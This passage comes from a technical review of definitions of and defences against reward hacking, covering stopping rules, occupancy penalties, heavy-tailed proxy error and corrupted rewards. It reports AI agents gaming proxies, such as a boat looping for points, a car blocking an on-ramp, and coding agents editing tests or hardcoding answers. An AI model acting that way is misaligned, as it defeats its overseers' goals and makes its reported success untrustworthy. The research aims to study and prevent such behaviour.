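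Take a step between two policies, and let β be the angle between that step and the proxy's projected arrow. If β + θ is more than 90°, some reward in the cone points partly against the step, so the true return might fall. If β + θ is at most 90°, no reward in the cone does. The designer can calculate β, because its cosine is the proxy return gained per unit of distance, divided by the length of the arrow. This gives the stopping rule, in which the algorithm halts before the first step for which

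[J₁(πᵢ₊₁) − J₁(πᵢ)] / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin(θ) · ‖M_τR₁‖

where J₁ is the proxy return and ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ is the distance between the two occupancy measures. In other words, it stops once the proxy return is rising too slowly for the distance covered.

The paper's pseudocode reverses this inequality in both the preprint and the ICLR version. It continues while the gain is at or below the threshold, which is when the rule requires it to stop. The theorem, its corollary and the proof match the inequality as stated above.

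In the race with the lagoon reward at 3, each unit of distance inside the triangle raises the proxy return by 2.408. With θ at its true value of 87°, the threshold is slightly lower, at 2.405, so the path may continue. Along the edge, the gain falls to 0.41, which is below the threshold, so the algorithm stops. The true return is then 0.77, the highest on the path.

If θ is an upper limit, no step before the stopping point can lower the true return. If the gain per unit of distance also never increases, as in steepest ascent, the stopping point has the best worst-case true return of any policy on the path. Karwowski and colleagues confirmed the first guarantee in their experiments, where the rule reduced the drop height to zero in every case. But if the designer sets θ too low, the guarantee no longer holds and the result may be as bad as with no rule.

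### The price of stopping

With the lagoon reward at 1.5, the gain per unit of distance is 1.29 inside the triangle and 0.20 along the edge. The threshold for an angle of 68° is 1.20, so the algorithm again stops at the edge, with a true return of 0.89, when continuing would have raised it to 2. But a true reward tilted equally far to the other side of the proxy would have fallen along that edge, and the designer cannot tell which of the two is the real one. To continue safely, the designer would have to know that the angle was below about 9°.

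Karwowski and colleagues found such losses across their experiments. The ranges below cover both measures of pressure. "Path" is a grid with a random penalty-free route between the corners.

| Environment | Average true reward lost by stopping early | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random environments | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grids | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

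The rule reduced true reward by almost nothing in at least half of the random environments, but typically by over two fifths in the cliff grids. In some runs it increased true reward, by as much as 62%. The losses were smaller when the angle was small.

Even when Goodharting occurs, whether the rule helps depends on the size of the drop. Among runs with a drop, a straight line fitted to the results puts the rule's average loss at 39% for the smallest drops, and the loss reaches zero only at a drop height of about 0.21. Most drops are small, so the rule usually loses more reward than Goodharting would. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it for situations where avoiding Goodharting is essential. They also prove an upper limit on how far the stopped policy can fall short of the best one, but this limit can be very loose. For the race with the lagoon reward at 1.5, it is about 2.3, while true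 returns only range from 0 to 2.

A reader of Karwowski and colleagues' forum post announcing the paper suspected that the rule would "stop so early as to be useless". For example, an agent in the video game *Mario* might get a point for each step to the right. A little optimisation makes it more likely to fall into the first pit, because an agent pressing buttons at random would never get that far. Further optimisation teaches it to jump over the pit. A rule that protected every goal served by the early training would also have to protect the goal of falling into pits, so it would stop training before the agent learned to jump. Another reader answered that a limit on the angle excludes goals so opposed to the proxy. That is right if the limit is tight, but nobody in the discussion had a satisfactory way to obtain one.

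A third reader pointed out that the path reaches a face exactly when the probability of some action falls to zero. A policy that stops at the first face is therefore still very random. In the race with the lagoon reward at 3, it stays on the course with probability only 0.56. The guarantee applies to the average over many runs, so a single run of such a policy could still go badly.

Karwowski and colleagues also suggest that, instead of stopping on a path, the designer can search all policies for the one with the best worst-case return over the cone. This amounts to rewarding the part of the occupancy measure that lies along the proxy's direction and penalising the part at right angles to it, with a penalty that grows with tan θ. Every local maximum of this objective is also a global one, so an algorithm can't get stuck at an inferior policy. However, both this method and the stopping rule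 need occupancy measures, which take a lot of computation in large environments. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) presents a method that also trains against a worst-case reward, but builds it from estimated occupancies and includes the estimation error in its guarantees.

The other alternative is to gather information at the stopping point. When training reaches it, the designer learns more about the true reward, for example through human feedback, and gets a new proxy with a smaller θ. Training then continues. If θ shrinks towards zero, this procedure ends at the best policy for the true reward after finitely many requests for information. It resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of updating the proxy at intervals, except that here the geometry determines when to update.

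### Approximation or generalisation?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made the main objection in the forum discussion. He liked the mathematics but thought it missed the central problem, because Goodhart's law is "about generalization, not approximation".

If a proxy is never off by more than ε for any option, it can at worst undervalue the best option by ε and overvalue another by ε. The option that scores highest on the proxy therefore has a true value within 2ε of the best. A proxy that is approximately right everywhere is safe to maximise, and the famous failures all involve proxies that stop being approximately right. Soviet factories paid by the number of nails made huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. The number of nails was a fair measure of output until factories began making them that small. Wentworth objected that the stopping rule assumes a limit on the angle, and so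 assumes the proxy is a good approximation.

An example with numbers can test this. Take an environment with 10,000 pairs of state and action, each with a true reward of 1 or −1. The proxy is correct on 9,999 of them. On the remaining pair the true reward is −1, but the proxy is too high by 10 and gives 9. Ignoring the projection, the cosine of the angle between the two rewards is

9,990 / (100 × 100.4) = 0.995

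which makes the angle 5.7°. By this measure the proxy is excellent. But if the action on the faulty pair leaves the agent where it is, a policy can stay there forever, scoring 9 a step on the proxy and −1 a step in truth. That is the best possible proxy score and the worst possible true one.

The example supports Wentworth on the main point. The angle gives all 10,000 pairs equal weight, so one large error barely changes it, but a policy can put all its weight on a single pair. Wentworth's own measure, the largest error ε, reflects the problem. It is 10 here, so the guarantee only limits the loss to 20 a step, which is uninformative because true rewards differ by at most 2.

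However, it doesn't show that the framework can't represent such failures or that the stopping rule fails to prevent them. With θ = 5.7°, the rule requires a gain of about 10 in proxy return per unit of distance. Moving weight from a pair worth 1 to the faulty pair gains 8 over a distance of √2, or 5.7 per unit, so the rule forbids it.

But the rule also forbids many improvements. Shifting weight evenly from m pairs worth −1 to m pairs worth 1 is always an improvement, and it gains √(2m) per unit of distance, which reaches 10 only if m is at least 50. The rule would therefore stop an agent from replacing one bad action with one good one, because the designer can't rule out that the good action is the faulty pair.

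Generalisation matters when the designer estimates θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on the amount of training data, or asking experts to judge the true reward directly. A designer who checked 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs at random would have a 90% chance of missing the faulty one. They would then find no disagreement and estimate the angle as zero. With θ = 0, the rule never stops optimisation while the proxy is still improving. If agents seldom visit the faulty pair, a designer who looked only at their ordinary behaviour would be even less likely to notice it. Wentworth's objection therefore applies better to the assumption that someone can supply θ than to the geometry.

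One of the paper's authors gave a similar answer in the discussion. Two rewards may look close under ordinary behaviour, such as killing snakes for a bounty, but be far apart when all states and actions count equally, and many cases of Goodhart's law are like this. The author therefore thought that equal weighting captured something about generalisation. The author also thought the results would be most useful in the scheme that alternates training with new feedback, where someone keeps re-estimating the angle. But equal weighting is only a partial answer, since the 10,000-pair proxy also looks good under it.

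### Random rewards and language models

Alex Turner, who had used closely related geometry in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), called the occupancy view "a really cool insight" that theorists had overlooked. But Turner had doubts about how much follows from it.

Turner thought it "extremely dubious" to assume that proxies and goals are random. Designers choose a proxy because it is related to the goal. If both were random, large angles between them would be normal, and so would Goodharting, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly at right angles. With 10,000 dimensions, the angle is typically within a degree of 90°.

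The experiment partly avoids this problem by mixing the two random rewards, which gives proxies at a range of distances. But the share of proxies at each distance depends on how the experimenters spaced the mixtures, so the 19.3% describes only that collection and doesn't estimate the chance that a real designer's proxy will Goodhart. A mixture also differs slightly from the true reward almost everywhere, while the worrying proxies, like the one with 10,000 pairs, may be exactly right in most places and badly wrong in a few.

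Turner also noted that existing guarantees for maximising an approximate reward are weak. The best allow a loss in return of 2/(1 − γ) times the largest error, which Turner called "horrible". This is Wentworth's 2ε added up over a long run, and it looks worse than it is because total returns grow by the same factor. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 allows a loss of 20, but the highest possible return is 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound's main weakness is that it depends on the largest error anywhere, which a designer rarely knows.

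The last objection was that training a language model by reinforcement learning is "probably extremely dissimilar" from climbing through a polytope of occupancy measures. Karwowski and colleagues compute their policies by value iteration, which requires a complete table of states and transition probabilities. A language model's training algorithm adjusts billions of parameters, each of which affects the model's behaviour in many states, and a small step in the parameters may not produce a small or straight step in occupancy. Even in the miniature race, whether the true return rises at all depends on whether one uses Boltzmann rationality or maximal causal entropy.

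Researchers sometimes optimise language models without training them further. In best-of-n sampling, which OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes, they draw n answers from a model and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The optimisation pressure is the number of draws, as in Garrabrant's taxonomy. OpenAI reports that picking the best of 64 answers from WebGPT, a model that browses the web, gave better results than the version trained by reinforcement learning.

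The curve does appear in language models. Karwowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who optimised a language model against a learned reward model and scored it with the "gold standard" reward on which the reward model had been trained. The gold score rose and then fell, and it fell less steeply when the reward model was larger or had more training data. This matches the prediction that closer proxies do less harm, but it would also follow from other explanations, including the rim of Garrabrant's disc. Testing the polytope account would require checking whether the score starts to fall where the model has almost stopped using some of its options.

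## Does comparison with ordinary behaviour give a better definition?

Designers choose a proxy by picturing how people or machines ordinarily behave and finding a measure that works under those conditions. They rarely check it against every possible state and action. Average speed, for example, is a fair measure of traffic flow as long as people drive normally. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan base a definition of reward hacking on this observation in *Correlated Proxies*. They represent ordinary behaviour by a reference policy, which they call a base policy. This policy determines which reward functions count as proxies and how bad a result must be to count as hacking.

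### The two parts of the definition

A reward function R̃ is a proxy for the true reward R if the two correlate over the states and actions that the reference policy produces:

r = E_ref[ (R̃ − J̃_ref)/σ̃ · (R − J_ref)/σ ] > 0

Here J̃_ref and J_ref are the means of the proxy and true rewards under the reference policy, and σ̃ and σ are the standard deviations of those rewards. The means use occupancies rescaled to sum to 1, so each occupancy is a share of the agent's discounted time.

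Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The proxy is hackable if this is true of at least one policy with the highest possible proxy return.

In the paper's traffic example, a few self-driving cars share a highway and its on-ramp with human drivers. The true reward is minus the total commute time, the proxy is average speed, and the reference policy imitates a standard model of human driving. Under that policy, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes. But a car trained to maximise average speed stops on the on-ramp and blocks everyone behind it. Traffic on the highway flows freely, so average speed rises, while the commutes of the trapped drivers grow without limit. Human drivers almost never stop on an on-ramp, so the correlation under the reference policy barely reflects this case.

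The miniature boat race shows how this differs from hackability as Skalse and colleagues define it. The reference policy here is the random boat, which stays or switches with equal probability in each state and has a true return of 0.75.

| | Lagoon reward 3 | Lagoon reward 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true reward under the random boat | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Best policy for the proxy | Looper | Racer |
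| True return of that policy | 0 | 2 |
| Hackable because some two policies change order | Yes | Yes |
| Hackable relative to the random boat | Yes | No |

The new definition separates the proxy that ruins the race from the one that wins it, which the older definition cannot do.

### Are the objections to earlier definitions fair?

Laidlaw and colleagues sensibly want a definition to distinguish reasonable proxies from reward functions unrelated to the goal. Optimising −R, for example, would lower the true reward, but nobody would call −R a hacked proxy. The correlation test excludes −R, whose correlation with the true reward is −1. However, the test accepts any positive correlation, even 0.01, and its result depends on the reference policy. With the coin-flipper as the reference, the boat race's original score has a correlation of −0.19 with the true reward. The score therefore doesn't qualify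 as a proxy, so the fall in true return from the coin-flipper's 2/3 to the looper's 0 doesn't count as hacking.

They also want a threshold for the true reward. A language model that produces nonsense after training has clearly hacked its reward, but one that produces mediocre answers may not have.

They reject Skalse and colleagues' definition because it requires an unhackable proxy to be equivalent to the true reward, which is too much to ask of a designer. But equivalence is necessary only if the agent can randomise freely, and Skalse and colleagues were describing when a proxy is safe under any improvement, not when it is a reasonable choice.

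Another approach, from research on robust decision-making, assumes that the proxy is never wrong by more than some constant. Laidlaw and colleagues object that real proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states, as on the blocked on-ramp. The objection is strong even if rewards are finite, because the constant that must then exist may be too large for the guarantee to be useful.

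They found little earlier literature on the threshold, but Marklund and colleagues point out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had plotted utility relative to its level before any optimisation.

### From correlation to a penalty

The definition also leads to a method for preventing hacking. First put both rewards in standard units, by subtracting their averages under the reference policy and dividing by their standard deviations. The proxy then splits into a part that follows the true reward and a leftover:

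proxy = r · (true reward) + leftover

Under the reference policy, the leftover averages 0 and has variance 1 − r². A new policy can raise the average leftover by spending more time where the proxy is too generous, which raises the proxy return without raising the true return. How far the average can rise depends on how much the agent's use of its time changes. The chi-squared divergence measures this change:

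χ² = Σ (η_new − η_ref)² / η_ref

where η_new and η_ref are the rescaled occupancies of the two policies. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average leftover is at most √((1 − r²)χ²). The gain in proxy return is therefore at most r times the gain in true return plus this amount. Rearranging gives Theorem 5.1 of *Correlated Proxies*:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²) ]

Both gains are in standard units, relative to the reference policy. The designer can't see the true gain, but can maximise the bracket, which amounts to maximising

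J(π, R̃) − λ√χ², with λ = σ̃√(1 − r²)

If the bracket is positive, the policy has a higher true return than the reference policy. The reference policy scores zero, so a policy that maximises the bracket cannot have a lower true return than the reference. The weaker the correlation, the larger the penalty needs to be.

Avoiding harm does not guarantee progress. In the race with the lagoon reward at 3, no policy makes the bracket positive, so the best choice is to keep the random boat, even though the racer would improve both the proxy and true returns. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that such environments exist for every r between 0 and 1. With the lagoon reward at 1.5, the penalised optimum stays on the course with probability 0.72 and has a true return of 1.12. This is higher than the random boat's 0.75 and the 0.89 from Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, but plain optimisation of the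 same proxy would reach 2.

This is closely related mathematically to that stopping rule, because a correlation is the cosine of an angle. But the correlation weights each state-action pair by how often the reference policy uses it, instead of weighting all pairs equally.

### Why compare occupancies instead of actions?

Developers already use a similar penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's preferences. They penalise the model for giving responses different probabilities than the original model does. They usually measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average of the logarithms of the probability ratios.

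Comparing action probabilities can miss large changes in what an agent ends up doing. In one of the paper's environments, a controller gives insulin to a simulated diabetes patient, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks almost identical to the reference policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

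The proof of the general result uses a similar trick. Suppose an agent can stay in a good state or leave it forever for a bad one, and the discount factor is 0.99. The reference policy leaves with probability 1% at each step, and a new policy leaves with probability 2%. The action probabilities differ by only one percentage point, but the share of time in the good state falls by a third. If the proxy ranks the bad state above the good one, the proxy return rises. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any penalty on action probabilities, there is an environment of this kind where some policy has a better penalised score than the reference policy but a lower true return.

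The distinction disappears for a chatbot that receives one prompt and gives one response, because its actions don't affect which prompts it sees. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction to matter once developers train language models over long conversations or with tools.

They also prefer chi-squared to KL divergence because chi-squared penalises unusual behaviour more heavily. If a policy produces some response 100 times as often as the reference does, the KL term for that response is about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, while the chi-squared term is about 100.

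### The experiments

Occupancies take too much computation to calculate in large environments, so the paper's algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), trains a second network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. The network's output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancies, and ORPO uses this estimate to lower the reward for behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows.

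Laidlaw and colleagues tested it in five environments:

- *Traffic*, as above.
- *Pandemic*, in which the agent sets lockdown rules and the proxy leaves out their political cost. The reference policy imitates a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies.
- *Glucose*, in which the reference policy imitates a standard insulin controller.
- *Chatbot*, in which a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward. The reference is the chatbot before RLHF.
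- *Tomatoes*, a small grid in which a robot waters plants. Standing in a sprinkler makes all the plants look watered. The reference policy was trained on the true reward and then made to act at random 10% of the time.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, for the best setting of each type of penalty. Higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
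|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Equivalent | Not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every environment, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, yet optimising the proxy without a penalty brought the true reward far below the reference policy's. The occupancy penalty beat the action penalty in every environment where the two differ. It closed 86% of the gap in true reward between the reference policy and training on the true reward in the glucose environment, but only 21% in the pandemic environment. In the tomato grid it beat training on the true reward, which had evidently not found the best policy.

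For the chatbot, the chi-squared penalty did slightly better than the usual KL penalty (16.94 against 16.81) and was more reliable. When another language model compared the trained chatbots with the original, the chi-squared versions won between 52% and 54% of the time across the five runs. The KL versions won between 12% and 54% of the time, because one of them hacked its reward. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the "true" reward because they found it could be hacked too.

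These results depend on choosing the right penalty strength, which the researchers did by looking at the true reward. A designer can't do that. In the traffic environment, reducing the penalty to a quarter of its best strength brought the hacking back, with a score of about −54,000. In the glucose environment, the strongest chi-squared penalty on states and actions gave about −113,000, well below the reference policy. The theorem rules this out for exact optimisation, so the approximations must be responsible.

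The experiments showed that the definition includes familiar cases of hacking, but not that it excludes harmless cases. The researchers chose environments where hacking was already known to occur, and tuned the training to produce it.

### Three hard cases

If the reference policy is very poor, a policy can exploit the proxy and perform almost as badly without counting as hacking. In the pandemic environment, the reference scores −12.26, although training on the true reward reaches −2.65, so a policy that exploited the proxy and scored −12 would not count. A good reference policy causes the opposite problem. With the strongest chi-squared penalty, the chatbot scored 16.13, just below the original's 16.37, so it counts as hacking even though the penalty had kept it very close to ordinary behaviour. The definition also fails for a reference policy whose true reward never varies, such as the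 racer, because the correlation is then undefined.

Even a perfect correlation doesn't prevent hacking if the reference policy never visits the dangerous states. Suppose the reference boat stays on the course with probability 0.6 and always leaves the lagoon at once. The proxy is wrong only about staying in the lagoon, which this boat never does, so the correlation is exactly 1. The looper still has the highest proxy return, and its true return of 0 is below the reference's 1. The definition correctly classifies this as hacking, but the recommended penalty is zero when r = 1. The theorem doesn't apply to the looper either, because it covers only policies that keep to states and actions the reference sometimes uses.

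Forbidding everything the reference policy never does would also rule out good new behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not help when improving requires doing something the reference policy never does.

The definition can also miss a large loss during training. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation system illustrates this, although it isn't an MDP. If the system starts out wasteful, with a true utility of 12, an efficient robot first spends the unused budget, which raises true utility to 18.8, and then sacrifices diversity and well-being until true utility is 14.1. The definition doesn't count this as hacking because the final utility is higher than the initial one, even though it is a quarter below the peak. If the system had started at 16, the same final state would have counted as hacking. Karwowski and colleagues' drop height measures the loss from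 the peak, which a designer needs to know when deciding when to stop. Deciding whether to deploy the system at all requires the comparison with the reference, because drop height doesn't show whether the result is better than no optimisation.

### What later work changed

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* keeps the definition but improves the bound. It considers every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy and works out the worst one for each policy. In standard units, the guarantee becomes

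true gain ≥ r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

For the looper, with the random boat as reference and the lagoon reward at 3, the original bound allows a loss of up to 2.45 standard deviations. The new bound allows 0.86, and the actual loss is 0.77. But both bounds become positive at the same point, so the new one does not certify improvement in any more cases. Policies trained against the worst true reward had better worst-case returns than ORPO's across five environments. The method has the same weakness, since nothing limits how bad the true reward might be in states the reference policy never visits.

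*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses the reference policy differently, as a comparison for human feedback. The method is for designers who have no high-performing reference policy to stay close to. They train a policy on the proxy, show people its runs beside the reference policy's, and ask which they prefer. The method then learns a correction to the proxy, trying to leave the reward unchanged where people agree with it. When they disagree, the method favours lowering the reward for the run they disliked over raising it for the other, on the assumption that most bad proxies assign too much reward.

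In the boat race, people would presumably prefer a run along the course to endless circling, so the correction would lower the lagoon reward. Once that reward fell below 2, the racer would have the highest proxy return. This approach handles unvisited states better than a penalty does, because it includes data from the states the optimised policy visits. However, it requires running the hacking policy, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real highway. On benchmarks that include the traffic and pandemic problems, the method needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch.

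Marklund and colleagues object to the threshold itself. The designer is free to choose the reference policy, so doing worse than it need not be harmful. And a single reference point has no scale, so a policy that falls slightly short counts the same as a disastrous one. They instead place performance between their own two reference points, the value with no agent and the value of events unrelated to human preferences. Performance is catastrophic to degree d, between 0 and 1, if it is at most

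d · (unrelated value) + (1 − d) · (value with no agent)

In their grid example, the two values are 0 and about 7.8, so a performance of 6 is catastrophic to degree 0.23 and a performance of 0 to degree 1. This supplies the missing scale, but Marklund and colleagues do not say what threshold a designer should use. The unrelated value is also hard to compute outside toy environments, while a designer can run a reference policy.

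### Other definitions from 2026

Several papers from 2026 define hacking without a reference policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a learned model of the environment exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment. The paper proves that every such case can be turned into a hackable pair of rewards, but not the reverse.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines hacking as a process in which optimisation systematically shifts probability towards outputs that maximise the proxy while making the true reward worse. This brings training back into the definition but sets no threshold. The survey attributes a similar idea to Skalse and colleagues, but their definition doesn't mention optimisation.

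*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses the economic theory of principals and agents to argue that hacking is the equilibrium under any finite system of evaluation. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about unmentioned attributes. The paper adds a "distortion index" for predicting the direction of the hacking, and recommends extending an evaluation whenever an agent gets new tools.

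Other papers define hacking by individual actions or outputs. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines it as the proxy greatly exceeding the true reward for some state-action pair. This is a poor guide to behaviour. Adding 100 to every proxy reward would make every pair qualify without changing which policy is best. A proxy can also mislead by being too low. If the boat's proxy were 0 on the course and 0.1 for staying in the lagoon, it would hardly exceed the true reward anywhere, but the looper would still have the highest proxy return.

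*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing outputs with each other. Hacking becomes possible when the proxy ranks a bad output above the truly best one. The paper adds that a bad output with a mediocre proxy reward can also slow training if the model initially produces it more often than the best output. The damage from an error therefore depends on the model's initial behaviour as well as on the reward function.

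Moya and colleagues call an answer a hack if it is wrong but the automatic checker accepts it. They explain why the share of hacks among accepted answers can grow. Training reinforces accepted answers in proportion to how often they occur, so it pushes harder towards hacks when more of the accepted answers are hacks. How the share changes also depends on what the answers have in common. If the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour hacks even more, the share grows faster, but this effect can also work in the opposite direction and shrink the share.

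They also prove that no method relying only on the training record, including penalties for departing from a reference policy, can guarantee fewer hacks without sacrificing correct answers. This result doesn't contradict Theorem 5.1, because the correlation r is information about the true reward that the training record lacks.

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) uses a working definition for coding agents based on the kind of act. Reward hacking is any approach that gets a passing score without a correct, general solution, such as editing the tests or returning hardcoded answers. The researchers gave the agents this definition as a written policy. An agent that solved 95 problems properly and hardcoded the answers to 5 more would be hacking under this policy, but not under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition if the reference agent solved only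 80.

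## Which formal work models noise, causation or opposing agents?

The MDP definitions compare a proxy with a goal but don't explain why the two differ. Other researchers model the source of the difference directly, as noise, a causal structure or another agent's response. Few of them took their ideas from the forum taxonomy.

### Noise with heavy tails

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy, M = G + ξ, and at first assume the goal and discrepancy are independent. Garrabrant uses the same formula for regressional failure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang model optimisation as keeping only the options with the highest proxy values, and track the correlation between proxy and goal among those options. They call the Goodhart effect weak if this correlation approaches zero and strong if it becomes negative.

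When the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, the effect is weak and very slow. If they contribute equally to the proxy, the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.71 over all options and still about 0.19 among the top millionth ranked by the proxy. The average goal value keeps rising as selection gets stricter.

The result changes if the discrepancy follows a power law, with probability density at x proportional to x^(−β). Very large discrepancies are then rare, but far more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, β is 4, and the smallest possible discrepancy is 0.1.

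| Share of options kept | Lowest proxy value kept | Average goal | Correlation of proxy and goal among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | – | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Top 5% | 1.1 | 0.92 | −0.30 |
| Top 1 in 14,000 | 3 | 0.60 | −0.07 |
| About the top millionth | 11 | 0.52 | −0.02 |

The correlation becomes negative because, under this power law, errors above any level x average 1.5x. An option with a goal value of 1 needs an error of at least 2 to reach a proxy value of 3. Such errors average 3, which gives an average proxy value of 4. An option with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 3, and such errors average 4.5, which is also its average proxy value. Among options that reach a proxy value of 3, those with lower goal values therefore tend to have higher proxy values.

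At very high thresholds, the average goal falls back towards 0.50, the value for a random choice, because almost every option that passes does so through a huge error. It cannot fall below 0.50, because when the error is independent of the goal, a higher goal always makes an option more likely to pass. Hard selection can therefore lose the benefit of optimising, but it would never count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition with random choice as the reference policy.

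If the goal and the discrepancy both follow power laws, the correlation approaches 1 when the goal has the heavier tail and eventually becomes negative when the discrepancy does. The harm may appear only under extreme selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, it appears only around the top one in 4 million.

They also suggest keeping at least a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the overall correlation. That share is 49% when ρ is 0.9 and 14% when it is 0.99. This limit is too strict for the example in the table, where the minimum share is 30% but the average goal rises until only about 8% of the options are left. The excess strictness comes from misplaced constants in the theorem behind the limit.

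El-Mhamdi and Hoang cite Manheim and Garrabrant in one sentence, for trying to separate the root causes of Goodhart's law, but don't use the categories in any of their theorems. They believe they were the first to link the law mathematically to the tail of the discrepancy.

### When the error depends on the goal

A forum critic of similar theorems objected to the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. The error is the difference between proxy and goal, so it will usually depend on the goal. One of the theorems' authors defended writing the proxy as goal plus error as natural when the proxy omits some terms of the goal or adds irrelevant ones, but agreed that independence was an extremely strong assumption and probably the work's biggest weakness.

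El-Mhamdi and Hoang's last theorem drops the assumption. They construct a case where the goal's average value falls without limit as selection gets stricter, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal. The error's tail is heaviest where the goal's value is lowest, so the highest proxy values come from terrible options.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users gradually come to prefer what they have already seen. The proxy underestimated this addiction, but it still had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal across randomly drawn algorithms. Out of 100,000 algorithms, the best scored 56,539 on the goal. The one with the highest proxy score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal. They consider the simulation suggestive rather than compelling.

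Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more systematically. They also redefine the types of effect by what happens to the average goal:

| Type | As selection on the proxy gets harder |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The proxy stays positively correlated with the goal, and the average goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation approaches zero, but the average goal still approaches its maximum |
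| Weak | The average goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The average goal approaches its minimum |

The same words therefore mean different things in the two papers. Normal noise counts as weak under the 2024 definitions and benign under the 2025 ones. The power-law example above counts as strong under the 2024 definitions but only weak under the 2025 ones, because the average goal returns to 0.50 and not to 0.

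For a jointly normal goal and discrepancy, dependence changes the size of the effect but not its type, as long as the goal varies more than the discrepancy. If their variances are a and b and their covariance is c, the average goal value at a high proxy threshold m is about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the goal makes up 67% of the proxy if the two are independent, 62% if c is 0.3 and 78% if c is −0.3. A negative covariance raises the goal's share because options with high goal values then tend to have discrepancies that lower their proxy values, so they need even higher goal values to pass the threshold.

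Their other case is an example of strong Goodhart. The goal follows an exponential distribution, and the error has a power-law tail and tends to be largest when the goal is near 0. As the proxy threshold for selection rises, the average goal falls toward 0, its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. At a threshold of 100, the average goal is about 0.0001 if the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², and about 0.000001 if it falls as 1/x³.

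Much of the surprise comes from measuring optimisation by the threshold rather than by the share of options kept. About one option in 10,000 passes the threshold in the heavier-tailed case, and one in a million in the lighter-tailed case. The average goal value roughly equals the share kept in both cases, so keeping the same share gives about equally bad results under either tail.

According to Majka and El-Mhamdi, Manheim and Garrabrant usefully separate the cases but do not fully formalise the problem. Majka and El-Mhamdi's own types describe how badly optimisation turns out, whereas the forum categories describe why it turns out badly.

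The workshop paper *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, comes closer to the forum's question. They ask whether learning from causally related variables can separate the proxy from the goal when the relations between the variables are unknown. They conclude that it can, and distinguish three causal structures: a confounding factor, much like the common cause in Garrabrant's causal category; "mirror confounding"; and a cascading structure.

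### Corrupted rewards

Reinforcement learning research on faulty reward signals began before the taxonomy. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) adds a corruption function C to an ordinary MDP. If the true reward in state s is r, the agent observes C_s(r). In the boat race, C leaves most rewards unchanged but raises them in the lagoon. In another example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, so C gives the maximum reward there whatever the true reward is.

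Everitt and colleagues prove that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half the largest possible loss. Every world has a counterpart in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r but the corruption keeps the observed rewards the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and whatever true reward it gains in one it loses in the other.

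They then assume that at most q states are corrupt. An ordinary agent learns about a state's reward only by visiting it, so it has no other evidence to check a faulty sensor against. If the agent can learn each state's reward from more than 2q different states, a majority vote gives the true reward. For instance, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen about the reward for standing in the shower.

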